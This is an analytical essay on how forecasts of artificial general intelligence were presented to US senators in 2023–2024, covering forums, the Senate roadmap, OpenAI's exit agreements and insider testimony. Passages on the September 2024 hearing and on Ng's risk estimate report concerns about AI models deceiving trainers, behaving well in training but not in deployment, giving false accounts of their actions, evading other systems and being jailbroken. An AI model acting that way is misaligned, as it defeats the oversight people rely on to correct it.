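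Kaplan added that better hardware and training methods multiply the effect of higher spending. For example, if spending triples in a year while chips become a third better and training methods twice as efficient, the combined effect is an eightfold increase. This is a good reason to expect continued improvement, but it doesn't show how much improvement AGI requires. Kaplan didn't use the term "AGI" or say what would count as the impact he had in mind.

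His statement also sounds less urgent than Dario Amodei's forecast about biological weapons five months earlier. The two are compatible because Amodei was not forecasting AGI, but a senator who heard only Amodei would have thought there was much less time than one who heard only his Anthropic co-founder.

*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023) gave no date for AGI. Mądry mentioned AGI mainly as a source of abundance and of help with human innovation, and presented these benefits as a reason to guard against catastrophe. His team was starting with four dangers: personalised persuasion, cyberattacks, models that act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. He said OpenAI wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurements and "data-driven predictions of catastrophic risk". The statement contained no such predictions,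 which is understandable for a new team.

The outsiders were more direct. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) used the term AGI, which he had avoided in the summary of his July testimony. He defined it as autonomous, general-purpose systems that match or surpass people in "most or all knowledge work". He wrote that he, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, all placed it between a few years and a few decades away. LeCun's inclusion is striking because he is well known for dismissing fears of AI catastrophe, though the range is wide enough to include people who disagree on much else.

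As in July, Bengio argued for acting early because preparation would take time. He wanted developers of potentially catastrophic systems to prove them safe before fully training them, as drug companies must prove a medicine safe before selling it. He also wanted regulators to have an off-switch.

In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) wrote that a growing number of researchers in universities and leading AI companies thought human-level AI increasingly likely within ten years, "and potentially within a few years". He cautioned that technical progress is notoriously difficult to predict, but he was much more certain that human extinction was the most likely outcome if developers built smarter-than-human AI before learning to control it. He asked for a licensing office, a registry of advanced chips and an international coalition that would forbid such systems until scientists agreed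 they were safe.

### Andrew Ng's objection

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor who runs AI Fund, told the same forum that fears of catastrophe were "vastly overhyped". Ng (2023) compared AI to the electric motor in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He argued that a powerful motor can do more damage than a weak one, but governments regulate cars and weapons rather than horsepower. Like IBM's Christina Montgomery in May, he wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI, such as medical devices and lending software, rather than the technology itself. He opposed rules that judged a model's risk by the computing power used to train it.

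Ng also tried to calculate the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 100 years. He split the scenario into three steps. He put the chance that a leading AI system would adopt a goal involving human extinction below 1 in 1,000, the chance that other leading AI systems would fail to spot and stop it below 1 in 100, and the chance that the first system would gain the means to kill everyone below 1 in 100. Multiplying these gives a chance below 1 in 10 million.

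Ng said the calculation was only an illustration and rested on debatable assumptions. Its structure is useful because someone who disagrees has to say which step is wrong. But the result is very sensitive to the inputs, and putting each step at 1 in 10 would raise it to 1 in 1,000. The later steps should also be more likely once the first has happened, because an AI capable of hiding a dangerous goal from its developers would probably be better than average at evading other systems and acquiring power.

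Ng's argument didn't depend on a date for AGI, and he didn't offer one. He thought talk of extinction took up congressional leaders' limited time for AI, leaving less for risky products already on sale. He repeated the familiar suspicion that large companies wanted licensing to keep out smaller rivals, and added that nonprofits could use fears of extinction to raise money. Some participants raised the same suspicion about large companies at the forum, but others told Miller that the group quickly rejected it. Ng agreed with his opponents on transparency and on paying government scientists to study the risks.

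In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023), then Senate majority leader, said he thought everyone could accept that AI posed both immediate and long-term risks, that the country needed enforceable guardrails, and that the government should support research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend. One reason he gave for that research was reducing "existential risk". He told reporters that the panel had been calmer than the public debate, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*.

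### The national security forum

That afternoon the four hosts held a forum on national security. None of the 21 participants came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The technology companies represented included Microsoft, Palantir, Scale AI and the defence firms Anduril and Shield AI, several of which sold AI to the military or hoped to. Civil liberties groups had two representatives and labour unions had one.

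In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks* (2023), the majority leader asked how the Pentagon and intelligence agencies could buy the best AI and what would happen if adversaries got ahead. Miller counted eight references to China, its government or its investors in about 450 words. Schumer did not mention AGI, although he had spent the morning asking about it.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, came closest to giving a timeline. In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, he predicted that models would become 1,000 to 10,000 times more powerful over ten years, slightly more than doubling each year, but he didn't say what he was measuring. He expected the next one or two generations of models to carry out plans with several connected steps, and future systems to have the abilities of a senior project manager. He drew conclusions about jobs and legal responsibility, but most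 of his advice concerned drones, military purchasing and $32 billion for civilian AI research.

Schmidt warned that American forces could lose their technological advantage within a decade if they adopted AI too slowly, whereas the morning's witnesses had worried that developers might move too fast. Both concerns can be valid, since an army could adopt reliable targeting software quickly while the country limited more autonomous systems. But nobody from the two AGI companies was there to help decide which systems to limit.

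Matthew Biggs, whose union represents professional and technical workers, objected to requests for "big bets" on AI. He said Congress should not throw billions at something "we're not even sure about" without strict oversight. *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023) nevertheless listed more money for defence AI as a point of consensus.

### What the roadmap said about AGI

The working group published its conclusions on 15 May 2024 in a 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. AGI appears by name only in the chapter on national security. In one passage, the group acknowledges that intelligence agencies were monitoring adversaries' work on advanced AI, including AGI, and asks committees to consider legislation to strengthen and continue that monitoring.

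In the other passage, on AGI itself, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group acknowledged great uncertainty about whether general-purpose systems will reach AGI, and noted that people disagree about what the term means and what threshold would count. It therefore encouraged committees to "better define AGI in consultation with experts", estimate how likely and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a suitable policy.

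Asking for a definition was sensible, because participants had given the senators estimates ranging from a few years to a few decades and had described what would arrive in different ways. But the senators had already consulted more than 150 experts when they passed the question on to unnamed committees in the roadmap. They set no deadline, budget or provisional definition, so a committee could do nothing without failing to meet any specific request.

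Other proposals in the roadmap would apply to AGI, though they did not use the term. The roadmap favoured rules based on what AI systems can do, which would cover short-, medium- and long-term risks and change as tests improved. It asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before release. It also suggested a framework for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as it does with nuclear secrets. The chapter on jobs called for policies for increasingly capable general-purpose systems that could replace workers.

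The group wanted annual spending on non-defence AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion as soon as possible. Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, noted that critics objected to the document's emphasis on innovation and its lack of detail. After the final forums, Rounds had said that the group was considering "five or six" bills but declined to name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023).

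### OpenAI's exit agreements

Two days after the roadmap appeared, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign unusually strict agreements. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that vested over time and entitled them to a share of future profits. Employees would normally expect to keep vested pay after leaving.

OpenAI told departing employees that they had 60 days to sign a release in order to keep their vested units. The release contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date and required them to keep the agreement secret. Former employees who signed could therefore not criticise OpenAI or tell anyone that a contract prevented them from doing so.

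Anyone who refused to sign risked losing the units, which for some people were worth millions of dollars. OpenAI also had leverage over former staff who kept their units. Its shares did not trade publicly, so employees generally had to wait for company-organised sales to turn their units into money, and OpenAI's documents allowed it to exclude former staff from those sales.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2024, even though he believed that refusing meant giving up most of his family's wealth. This makes it hard to dismiss his warnings as salesmanship, though he could still be mistaken.

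Altman responded publicly on 18 May, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, that he was embarrassed by the provision, and that he had not known about it. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents giving OpenAI these powers. The signature doesn't prove that he lied, since executives sign many documents they have not read closely, but it does make him responsible for the terms. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and released most of them from the non-disparagement clause.

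OpenAI's threat could deter employees from speaking to a senator's staff even if the company never carried it out, because they would have known what the contract said but not that it would never be enforced. The silence of former OpenAI staff before May 2024 was therefore poor evidence that they had no concerns.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter. William Saunders signed under his own name and attached the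 letter to his Senate testimony that September.

The signatories listed risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that might end in human extinction. They gave no date for AGI. They argued that companies held information about their systems' abilities and weaknesses that outsiders lacked, had little obligation to share it, and had financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments could supervise the companies effectively, they wrote, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

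They asked companies to accept four principles:

- A company would not use agreements to prevent criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with financial benefits they had already earned.
- It would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It would support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
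- It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The last principle is the most demanding for companies. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid unnecessary disclosures and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to be free to go public. A company could reasonably object that a worried employee might misjudge a risk and reveal information useful to competitors or attackers. The signatories answered that companies could avoid this by setting up a process that employees could trust.

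The Decoder reported that OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline and had recently formed a safety and security committee. Altman sat on that committee. An internal hotline can handle many problems, but a complaint may be about the company's management, so the letter called for a way to report concerns to regulators and independent experts as well.

### The gap in whistleblower law

The letter's signatories considered existing whistleblower protections inadequate because these focus on illegal conduct, and governments did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. For example, an engineer might believe that a company is about to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, after testing it for only a week. If no law requires longer testing, the company may be acting legally. The engineer might then have no protection against being fired, or sued for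 breaking a confidentiality agreement, however serious the danger.

In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers partly got around this problem by complaining to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces investment law, about OpenAI's employee agreements rather than its technology. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations of securities law to the agency. The Washington Post reported on 13 July that, according to the whistleblowers, the agreements had required staff to get OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities and to give up their right to SEC whistleblower payments.

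OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The complaint could make it safer to report suspected fraud. For example, an employee might be able to tell the SEC if OpenAI had misled investors about its safety tests. The complaint could not help an employee whose only concern was that a lawful project was too dangerous.

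### The senators' letters

Five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024. They were Brian Schatz of Hawaii, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, Peter Welch of Vermont and Mark Warner of Virginia, all Democrats, and Angus King, an independent from Maine. Warner chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. The senators asked whether OpenAI would stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, how employees could raise concerns, and whether the company would let government experts test its next major model before release. They also asked about its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research.

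OpenAI answered within about two weeks. Altman said publicly that the company had cancelled the non-disparagement terms for current and former staff and was working with the government's AI Safety Institute on early access to its next model. He also said OpenAI remained committed to spending at least 20% of its computing resources on safety "across the entire company". The original pledge, made in July 2023, was to devote 20% of the computing power OpenAI had then secured to controlling superintelligent AI. The new wording could cover a much wider range of safety work, including work on ordinary products.

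Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long record of supporting whistleblowers, had received the SEC complaint and wrote to Altman separately at the beginning of August. He wanted evidence that OpenAI had changed its agreements. His concern did not depend on when AGI would arrive, since an employee's right to contact the government matters on any timeline. The following year he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which was meant to cover warnings about dangers that were not yet illegal.

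## The September 2024 Senate hearing with former insiders

On 17 September 2024, six weeks after Grassley wrote to Altman, four people who had worked inside AI companies testified about their concerns at a public hearing of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. They were Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, David Evan Harris and William Saunders, who had signed the Right to Warn letter. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office announced the session in *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* as a hearing on protecting consumers from AI's harms, the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress.

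The four witnesses disagreed about AGI, even though all were labeled "insiders". Saunders thought it might be three years away. Toner reported what people in the companies expected but said she didn't know herself. Mitchell doubted that AGI was a sensible goal, and Harris told the subcommittee that the date might not matter much.

Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, welcomed the witnesses as a check on the executives who had testified earlier. He said those executives had made "rosy predictions" and always seemed to have a large financial interest in them. Toner and Saunders no longer worked for OpenAI, which removes one reason to discount what they said about timing. But they had formed their expectations about AI largely in the same places as the executives, so their agreement with the executives is not independent evidence about when AGI will arrive.

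### Toner on what people in the companies expected

Toner named seven companies with the explicit goal of building AGI: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. She said in both her written and spoken testimony that many of the people involved thought they could get there in 10 or 20 years, and that some believed it might take only one to three. She also said in both that she did not know how long the country had to prepare for AI smarter than humans.

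She put no numbers on "many" and "some". She drew on her time on OpenAI's board and several years of conversations with researchers and executives, and the subcommittee could not check whether "some" meant a twentieth of the staff or a third. People who join a company to build AGI are also more likely than their peers elsewhere to think it can be done soon.

Her own claim was more cautious. Even if the shortest estimates were wrong, she wrote, human-level AI within a decade or two was a real possibility that required serious preparation now. To explain why researchers took this possibility seriously, she contrasted the public's view of ChatGPT as a sudden leap with the view of the people who built it, who saw it as one step in years of progress with plenty of room for more. In a footnote she quoted the AI researcher Samuel Bowman, who had written that language models become predictably more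 capable as investment rises, but that many of their important behaviours emerge unpredictably. If he is right, a developer can be confident that the next model will be better without knowing which new abilities it will have, which makes it very hard to predict when AGI will arrive.

AI companies often argued that the science of making AI safe was too young for regulation. Toner told senators that the companies were, in effect, admitting they couldn't tell when their systems would become smarter than people or how to prevent massive harm. In her paraphrase, market pressure pushed them to build faster anyway, so they promised to be "extra, extra safe."

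She wanted Congress to begin with measures that would be useful whether AGI came soon or late. Developers of high-stakes systems would have to disclose their safety tests, risk management and any serious incidents, including for models they used only internally. The government would pay for research into measuring AI and hire more people who understood it. Officials would then be better able to notice rapid progress and could tighten oversight "perhaps quickly, perhaps slowly", as needed. This is a sensible approach when the date is unknown, because most of the measures would produce information. It would be too slow if the shortest estimates were right, since Congress would have to pass one set of rules, learn from it and pass another within three years.

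### Saunders's forecast

Saunders wrote that "there are still significant gaps to close", but he believed it was "plausible" that someone could build AGI "in as little as three years", or by about September 2027. He was using the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

Saunders's main evidence was o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. The model works through a problem at length before answering. In high school, Saunders had trained for years for an international computer science competition. He said OpenAI's earlier system would have failed to qualify for it, but the new one could win a gold medal, "doing better than me in an area relevant to my own job".

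A jump that large in one generation is a good reason to expect rapid progress. It was also relevant to one of Stuart Russell's reasons for doubting that AGI was close, since he had told the same subcommittee in July 2023 that language models could not deliberate for long before answering. But competition problems come with a complete description of the task and a quick way to check the answer, and most jobs have neither. An engineer, for example, may spend weeks finding out what a customer needs. Saunders did not say which gaps remained between o1 and AGI, or why three years might be enough to close them, so senators had to rely mostly on his judgment.

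He also called o1 the first system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Helping experts is a smaller step than the one Dario Amodei forecast in 2023, which was AI that would let many more people carry out an attack. Later in the hearing, Saunders treated help for novices as a future danger for which OpenAI was not ready.

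### Saunders on whether OpenAI would be ready

The forecast mattered to Saunders because he doubted that OpenAI could prepare in time. He had spent three years on the company's team that researched how to understand and control AI systems. OpenAI had renamed the team Superalignment by the time he resigned in February 2024.

He first addressed theft, saying that for long periods while he was at OpenAI, security flaws would have allowed him or hundreds of other employees to bypass the access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. This is some of the most valuable testimony of the day because it concerns what a witness under oath saw at work and doesn't depend on assumptions about the future. He had left seven months before the September hearing, so his testimony could not show how good OpenAI's security was by then.

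The next problem was supervision. Human trainers reward a model when it appears to do the right thing, which works while they can tell good behaviour from bad. A more capable model might find new ways to manipulate them, or behave well in training and misbehave once customers are using it. The Superalignment team's job was to find a better method, but Saunders said "we had to figure it out as we went along". By the time he testified, the team no longer existed. Its leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

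Blumenthal read out a statement by one of those leaders, Jan Leike, who had moved to Anthropic. Leike had written that OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generation of models and that he worried it was not on course to do so. Saunders, who had worked under him, described what preparation would involve. OpenAI would first have to secure dangerous models so that nobody could steal them before the company understood what they could do. It would then need a way to sell a model that was useful to millions of people but could also help someone make a biological weapon. Every system at the time was vulnerable to "jailbreaking", in which a user finds wording that gets past the safeguards. Finally, the company would have to manage models that might be smarter than the people supervising them.

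Saunders expected OpenAI to reply that it was improving. He wrote that he and other employees who had resigned doubted the company would "be ready in time", and he thought the whole industry had the same incentive to hurry. He asked for outside testing before and after a model's release, with shared results, and for an independent oversight body like the one Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed.

His argument depends on how fast research into more capable systems moves relative to work on controlling them. A company with 20 years to prepare could rebuild a safety team several times. The security flaws were a risk whether or not AGI was close, because a thief could have used them to steal GPT-4.

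### Mitchell's objection to AGI as a goal

Mitchell had founded Google's Ethical AI team and was now chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though she testified in a personal capacity. In *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) traced her concerns to a 2015 experiment. She had shown an AI system a series of photographs of a huge explosion at an oil storage terminal that wounded dozens of people, and the system commented on how great it was. Its training data was full of cheerful remarks about pictures. She concluded that developers were overlooking the link between what they fed into a system and the harm it might do.

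In an appendix on common misunderstandings, she called "general purpose" a myth, or "a way of not being clear". She argued that developers collect an enormous amount of data that happens to contain examples of many tasks. In her view, calling the resulting system general means only that they have not specified those tasks, not that they have shown it will work for everything.

Mitchell took the same view of AGI when Blumenthal invited predictions at the end of the hearing. She said she didn't know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence. She could understand a system that did well on many tasks that people also do and care about, but thought it was a mistake to group those tasks together and call the result human-like. She said trying to build AGI "might be inherently problematic" if developers were not focusing on the specific tasks a system should perform. She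 said they could instead choose the tasks first and build a model for each, which would give people more control because researchers could thoroughly test each system in the one area where it was supposed to help.

This is a strong objection to the way people forecast AGI, because nobody can check a prediction of human-level AI that does not name the tasks and the standard of performance. The objection is a much weaker reason to think that AGI is distant, and Mitchell did not use it as one. Companies were making money from general models because customers kept finding uses that the developers had not listed. Those companies could still build a system that does most office work, even if she was right that separate, narrower tools would be safer.

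Mitchell also considered extreme risks, such as a model that activates weapons while giving false explanations of what it has done. She wrote that such behaviour was most likely when the training data contained something similar. Researchers could vary the data under controlled conditions, observe how behaviour changed, and repeat the test with larger models. This would help predict both current discrimination and future disasters, so she thought the solutions to current and long-term dangers were "largely the same".

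She acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether a model could do things that had no counterpart in its data. If it can't, inspecting the data would make AI much more predictable. Saunders worried that it can, and that a model could therefore learn to deceive its trainers because deception earned it rewards, even if nobody had supplied examples.

### Harris on why the date might not matter

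Harris had worked on civic integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company Meta from 2018 to 2023, and said that neither team still existed. His opening statement was about the failure of voluntary promises. In 2018 Facebook had tried to show users fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok offered viral videos instead, and by 2024 Facebook and Instagram were promoting similar videos to win back their audience. He concluded that when one company behaves responsibly, a less responsible one takes its place, so the law has to say "shall" instead of "may".

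At the end of the hearing, Harris told Blumenthal the good news that the question of when AGI would arrive "might not be that important for you". Harris worked on bias, elections, deepfakes and harm to children, but his Berkeley colleague Stuart Russell had invited him to conferences where hundreds of computer scientists were trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity. As a sociologist, he had found it hard to decide what he thought of their fears. On policy, though, he found "almost no disagreement". They too wanted licensing, registration, legal liability and provenance technology, which shows whether AI produced a piece of content.

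Harris was right that people can agree on a law without agreeing on a forecast, as legislators often do. However, the agreement was partly on broad measures such as licensing, rather than on what those measures would require. A licence intended to prevent deepfakes might require an image generator to label its output, while one intended to prevent a loss of control might forbid a company to train a powerful model until it had proved it could shut the model down. The second would cost far more and would be hard to justify if AGI were 50 years away. Some of what Saunders wanted, such as protecting models from foreign spies, would do little about biased hiring software. The expected date of AGI therefore matters more for stricter rules.

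### How the forecasts lost their hedges

Blumenthal mentioned AGI before any witnesses spoke. According to the transcript Hendrix published, he said the idea that AI might match human intelligence in 10 or 20 years was "no longer that far out in the future". He called it "here and now" and said "one to three years has been the latest prediction" before the committee.

Blumenthal was presumably drawing on Toner's written statement, which contains both ranges. She had given them as the opinions of two groups at the same time, a larger one that expected AGI in 10 or 20 years and a smaller one that thought it could come much sooner. Blumenthal called the shorter range the "latest", as if experts had revised their estimate downwards, and left out both the word "some" and Toner's admission that she did not know. He then said that AI as smart as people would be able to deceive and manipulate them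 and might have "a mind of its own" in warfare, and concluded that there was no time to lose.

Toner gave the full version a few minutes later, but nobody pointed out the difference. A senator who heard only Blumenthal's opening would have thought that a witness had predicted AGI by 2027 at the latest. Blumenthal had also shortened witnesses' forecasts in July 2023, when he told Amodei, Bengio and Russell that they all agreed superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away.

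Saunders mentioned three years twice and meant different things by it, so his testimony is also easy to oversimplify. In his opening statement, the three years referred to AGI. At the end of the hearing, he said he saw "at least a 10% chance" that something that could cause a catastrophe would exist within about three years. He added that many people inside OpenAI talked about similar things, and that it was "probably going to be longer".

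He was estimating the chance that a dangerous system would exist, not the chance that it would cause a catastrophe. He also did not say that the system would have to be AGI, and a model that could plan a biological attack might still be unable to do most jobs. "At least 10%" and "probably going to be longer" together imply a probability between 10% and 50% that a dangerous system would exist within three years. Someone who reports that an OpenAI insider told the Senate to expect AGI in three years is combining the date he gave at the start with the warning he gave at the end, and omitting both "plausible" and "probably going to be longer".

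In the same answer, Saunders was less cautious about the longer term. He said that if the danger didn't arrive in three years, it would arrive in five or 10, because "the stuff is coming down the road". He gave no probability or further evidence for that. But his reason for resigning depended only on his first estimate, a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophically dangerous product within three years. That chance would alarm most engineers, and he said he wasn't comfortable working for a company that didn't take it seriously.

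The Senate Judiciary Committee's page for the hearing includes the four written statements but no answers to questions for the record, which could have established exactly what each witness meant. The main evidence is therefore the written statements and the transcript.

Press accounts emphasized different parts of the testimony. TechTarget ranked AGI and the lack of AI policy as the insiders' top concerns and quoted Saunders saying that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) began with the call for oversight, then covered Saunders's account of weak security. Whistleblowers Blog's *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry Discussed* focused on protecting employees who speak up. In *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, a post from Princeton's technology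 policy centre, CITP, an observer who attended the hearing reported that the witnesses had stressed it was not too late to act. Readers of these accounts could easily have formed quite different ideas of how urgent the witnesses thought AGI was.

### Hawley's questions about OpenAI and China

Of the seven senators who took part in the hearing, only Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, used the term AGI. Hawley got the most revealing answer about timing without using the term.

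Hawley spent his whole round questioning Toner. She had previously said that Altman gave OpenAI's board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and Hawley asked her to elaborate. Toner said she could do so only within her duty of confidentiality. She referred him to the deployment safety board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to coordinate safety decisions about products using OpenAI's models. She had just told Blumenthal that Microsoft had reportedly released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the safety board's approval.

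OpenAI had since adopted a preparedness framework, its internal rules for testing models for catastrophic risks. Toner praised the idea but said people had raised concerns about whether the company could comply with it. She also worried that OpenAI had reassigned the respected expert it had brought in to run the preparedness team. She didn't name him, but Aleksander Mądry had held that job when he attended the Senate's private forum in December 2023.

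Hawley then read out Altman's 2023 statement to the subcommittee that, before releasing any new system, OpenAI carried out extensive testing, brought in outside experts and put robust monitoring in place. Hawley asked whether that was accurate.

Toner replied that this could be an accurate description of the company's activities, but that what mattered was how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had. A safety team might help design a product from the beginning, or it might receive the finished product two weeks before launch with instructions to do its best. Altman's description would fit either case. Her answer gave Hawley no grounds for accusing Altman of misleading Congress, but it showed how little a senator could learn from a general assurance.

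Hawley pressed Toner again, asking whether OpenAI was doing enough to vet its products and protect the public. "I think it depends entirely on how rapidly their research progresses," Toner said. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, but said they might well be wrong, in which case she was "somewhat less concerned".

This answer connected timelines to policy more clearly than any other at the hearing. Safety procedures that would be adequate if AI improved slowly could be dangerously weak if it improved fast, so judging OpenAI's procedures required judging its forecasts. The obvious next step was to ask what those aggressive predictions were and what would count as evidence for them, but Hawley moved on to China.

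He said that many earlier witnesses had warned the subcommittee against losing a race with China and had usually concluded that Congress should do little or nothing. Toner, whose research covered Chinese AI, agreed that the competition was important but said people used it as "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate". She said that China regulated its own AI industry heavily, that its companies were scrambling to keep up with American ones, that its economy was struggling, and that US export controls limited its access to advanced chips. She thought it was a mistake to treat China as if it were "about to pass us at any moment".

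She also rejected the assumption that regulation must slow a country down. Consumers distrusted AI, she said, and surveys suggested they were less likely to use a product if its description mentioned AI. Light rules that made products more trustworthy could increase demand. When Blumenthal returned to the subject, she compared this with credit cards. Banks invested in better security once regulators made them pay for fraudulent transactions.

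Toner's assessment of China could become outdated quickly, because it depended on how good Chinese models were in September 2024. Her point about regulation would last longer, but it applies best to the kind she recommended. Disclosure rules and audits need not delay a company's research much. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework also included licensing, which could delay a new model for months if the licensing body was slow or strict. Toner praised the senators' work on the framework, but her own recommendations did not include licences for AI developers. Someone who believed that a few months could decide the race with China could reasonably accept her audits and still oppose the senators' licences.

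Saunders argued that the United States could lose the race by being careless. If a foreign government stole a cutting-edge American system before anyone knew it was dangerous, both countries would have it and each would fear the other's use of it. "I don't think you can have a lead without being really careful about security," he told Blumenthal, after Hawley had finished asking questions. This is probably the witnesses' most persuasive argument for a senator concerned mainly with national security, because it presents regulation as a way to protect an American advantage.

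### Blackburn on systems that act

Blackburn wanted Congress to pass a national online privacy law before it regulated AI. She asked Toner about Meta's plan to train its models on British users' public posts. Toner said she understood that Meta was already doing this to Americans, who had no equivalent privacy law, and that British rules had made the company more careful. Harris said he had looked for the opt-out setting and found it wasn't available in the United States.

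Blackburn then asked about the difference between intelligence and agency, or between systems that think and systems that act. She asked whether the two posed separate threats and how agency related to AGI.

Toner said chatbots and agents were distinct but closely connected. Companies could turn a chatbot into an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, by adding some software. The agents of 2024 were "pretty basic", and an early commercial version might book a flight or schedule a meeting. Developers hoped for much more. Toner recalled that Mustafa Suleyman, an AI executive at Microsoft, had talked about giving an AI about $100,000 and having it earn $1 million by running a business. She said researchers were excited because they thought they might be on the way to systems that pursue complicated goals in the real world. Every leading company she knew of, she said, was working on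 agents.

This gave senators something more concrete to watch than a date. They could ask each year how long and complicated a task an agent could complete without help, to get some idea of whether AGI was approaching. Blackburn, who had already run over her time, did not follow up on it. She finished by talking about Tennessee's musicians and her bill to stop AI from copying people's voices and likenesses.

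### Durbin, Kennedy, Klobuchar and Padilla

Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, asked whether the government could regulate an industry it did not understand. The government had run the Manhattan Project itself, he said, but private companies were building AI. Mitchell thought the government could hire the necessary experts, although technology companies were offering pay packages worth $1 million. She suggested letting officials inspect a company's work under a confidentiality agreement. Harris wanted more money for the AI Safety Institute, a new testing body within the Commerce Department. Toner later added that pay was only part of the problem. She knew several people who wanted to work for the government but had found its hiring process impossible.

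John Kennedy of Louisiana asked what the proposed laws would do. After Harris explained provenance, Kennedy summarised it as "notice", meaning that a company should tell people when they are dealing with a robot. He then asked what good a licence would do, and Harris compared it with medicine and law, where practitioners who break the profession's rules can lose the right to practise. Kennedy said the witnesses were plainly very bright, but that the American people did not understand what they were talking about, adding, "and frankly, many times, neither do I".

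Kennedy ended by asking why existing liability law wasn't enough. Toner said it was unclear who should pay when AI caused harm, because one company might build a model, another might turn it into a product and a third might use it. Courts had not been very successful at assigning responsibility for faulty software. Kennedy had doubts about regulation, and his questions showed how much the witnesses still had to work out. Harris's code of conduct for AI, for example, amounted at this stage to rules against harming people, discriminating against them or giving them bad advice.

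Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about journalism and elections. Mitchell told her that news organisations were already replacing reporters with AI, which could only draw on the past and would spread its biases through everything it wrote. Klobuchar had a bill with Hawley to ban deepfakes of federal candidates and another with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, to require labels on political advertisements that used AI. Both had passed the Rules Committee, but she said Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, was holding them up with an election less than two months away. An AGI law based on disputed forecasts was unlikely to do better than these narrow bills, which addressed a visible problem and had support from both parties.

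Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked about an agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic had just made to let the AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. Toner and Mitchell welcomed it, though neither had seen the details. Mitchell said independent tests could reveal when a company had exaggerated what its technology could do. Toner expected most of the testing to take place in private, so she advised Congress to stay in close contact with the institute and ask whether it had enough access, money and staff.

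Padilla's question was relevant to AGI, though he never mentioned it. Toner had testified that there was no agreed method for measuring progress towards AGI. A government laboratory that tested each new model before release could begin to develop such a method, and could tell Congress how fast abilities were improving without relying on the companies or their former employees.

Padilla also asked Mitchell to explain the lack of a science of training data. She compared AI development to baking without a recipe. A cook knows what an extra egg will do to a cake, she said, but AI developers combine their ingredients and find out afterwards what they have made.

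### Incentives inside the companies

Blumenthal asked whether companies rewarded employees for making products safer. Harris said he had met a Facebook employee who avoided safety teams because their greatest success was preventing harm, which looks like no accomplishment in a performance review. Mitchell said she had seen the same problem. People who worked on safety and ethics were promoted more slowly, she said, so fewer of them rose high enough to change how a company behaved.

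Saunders said OpenAI's goals included "maintaining research velocity", which made it reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow researchers down. Staff would often agree on a release date with customers and then fit the safety work into the remaining time. Toner gave the example of GPT-4o, a model with a voice assistant, which OpenAI launched the day before a Google event. People inside the company reportedly complained that they could not fully carry out the safety work OpenAI had promised.

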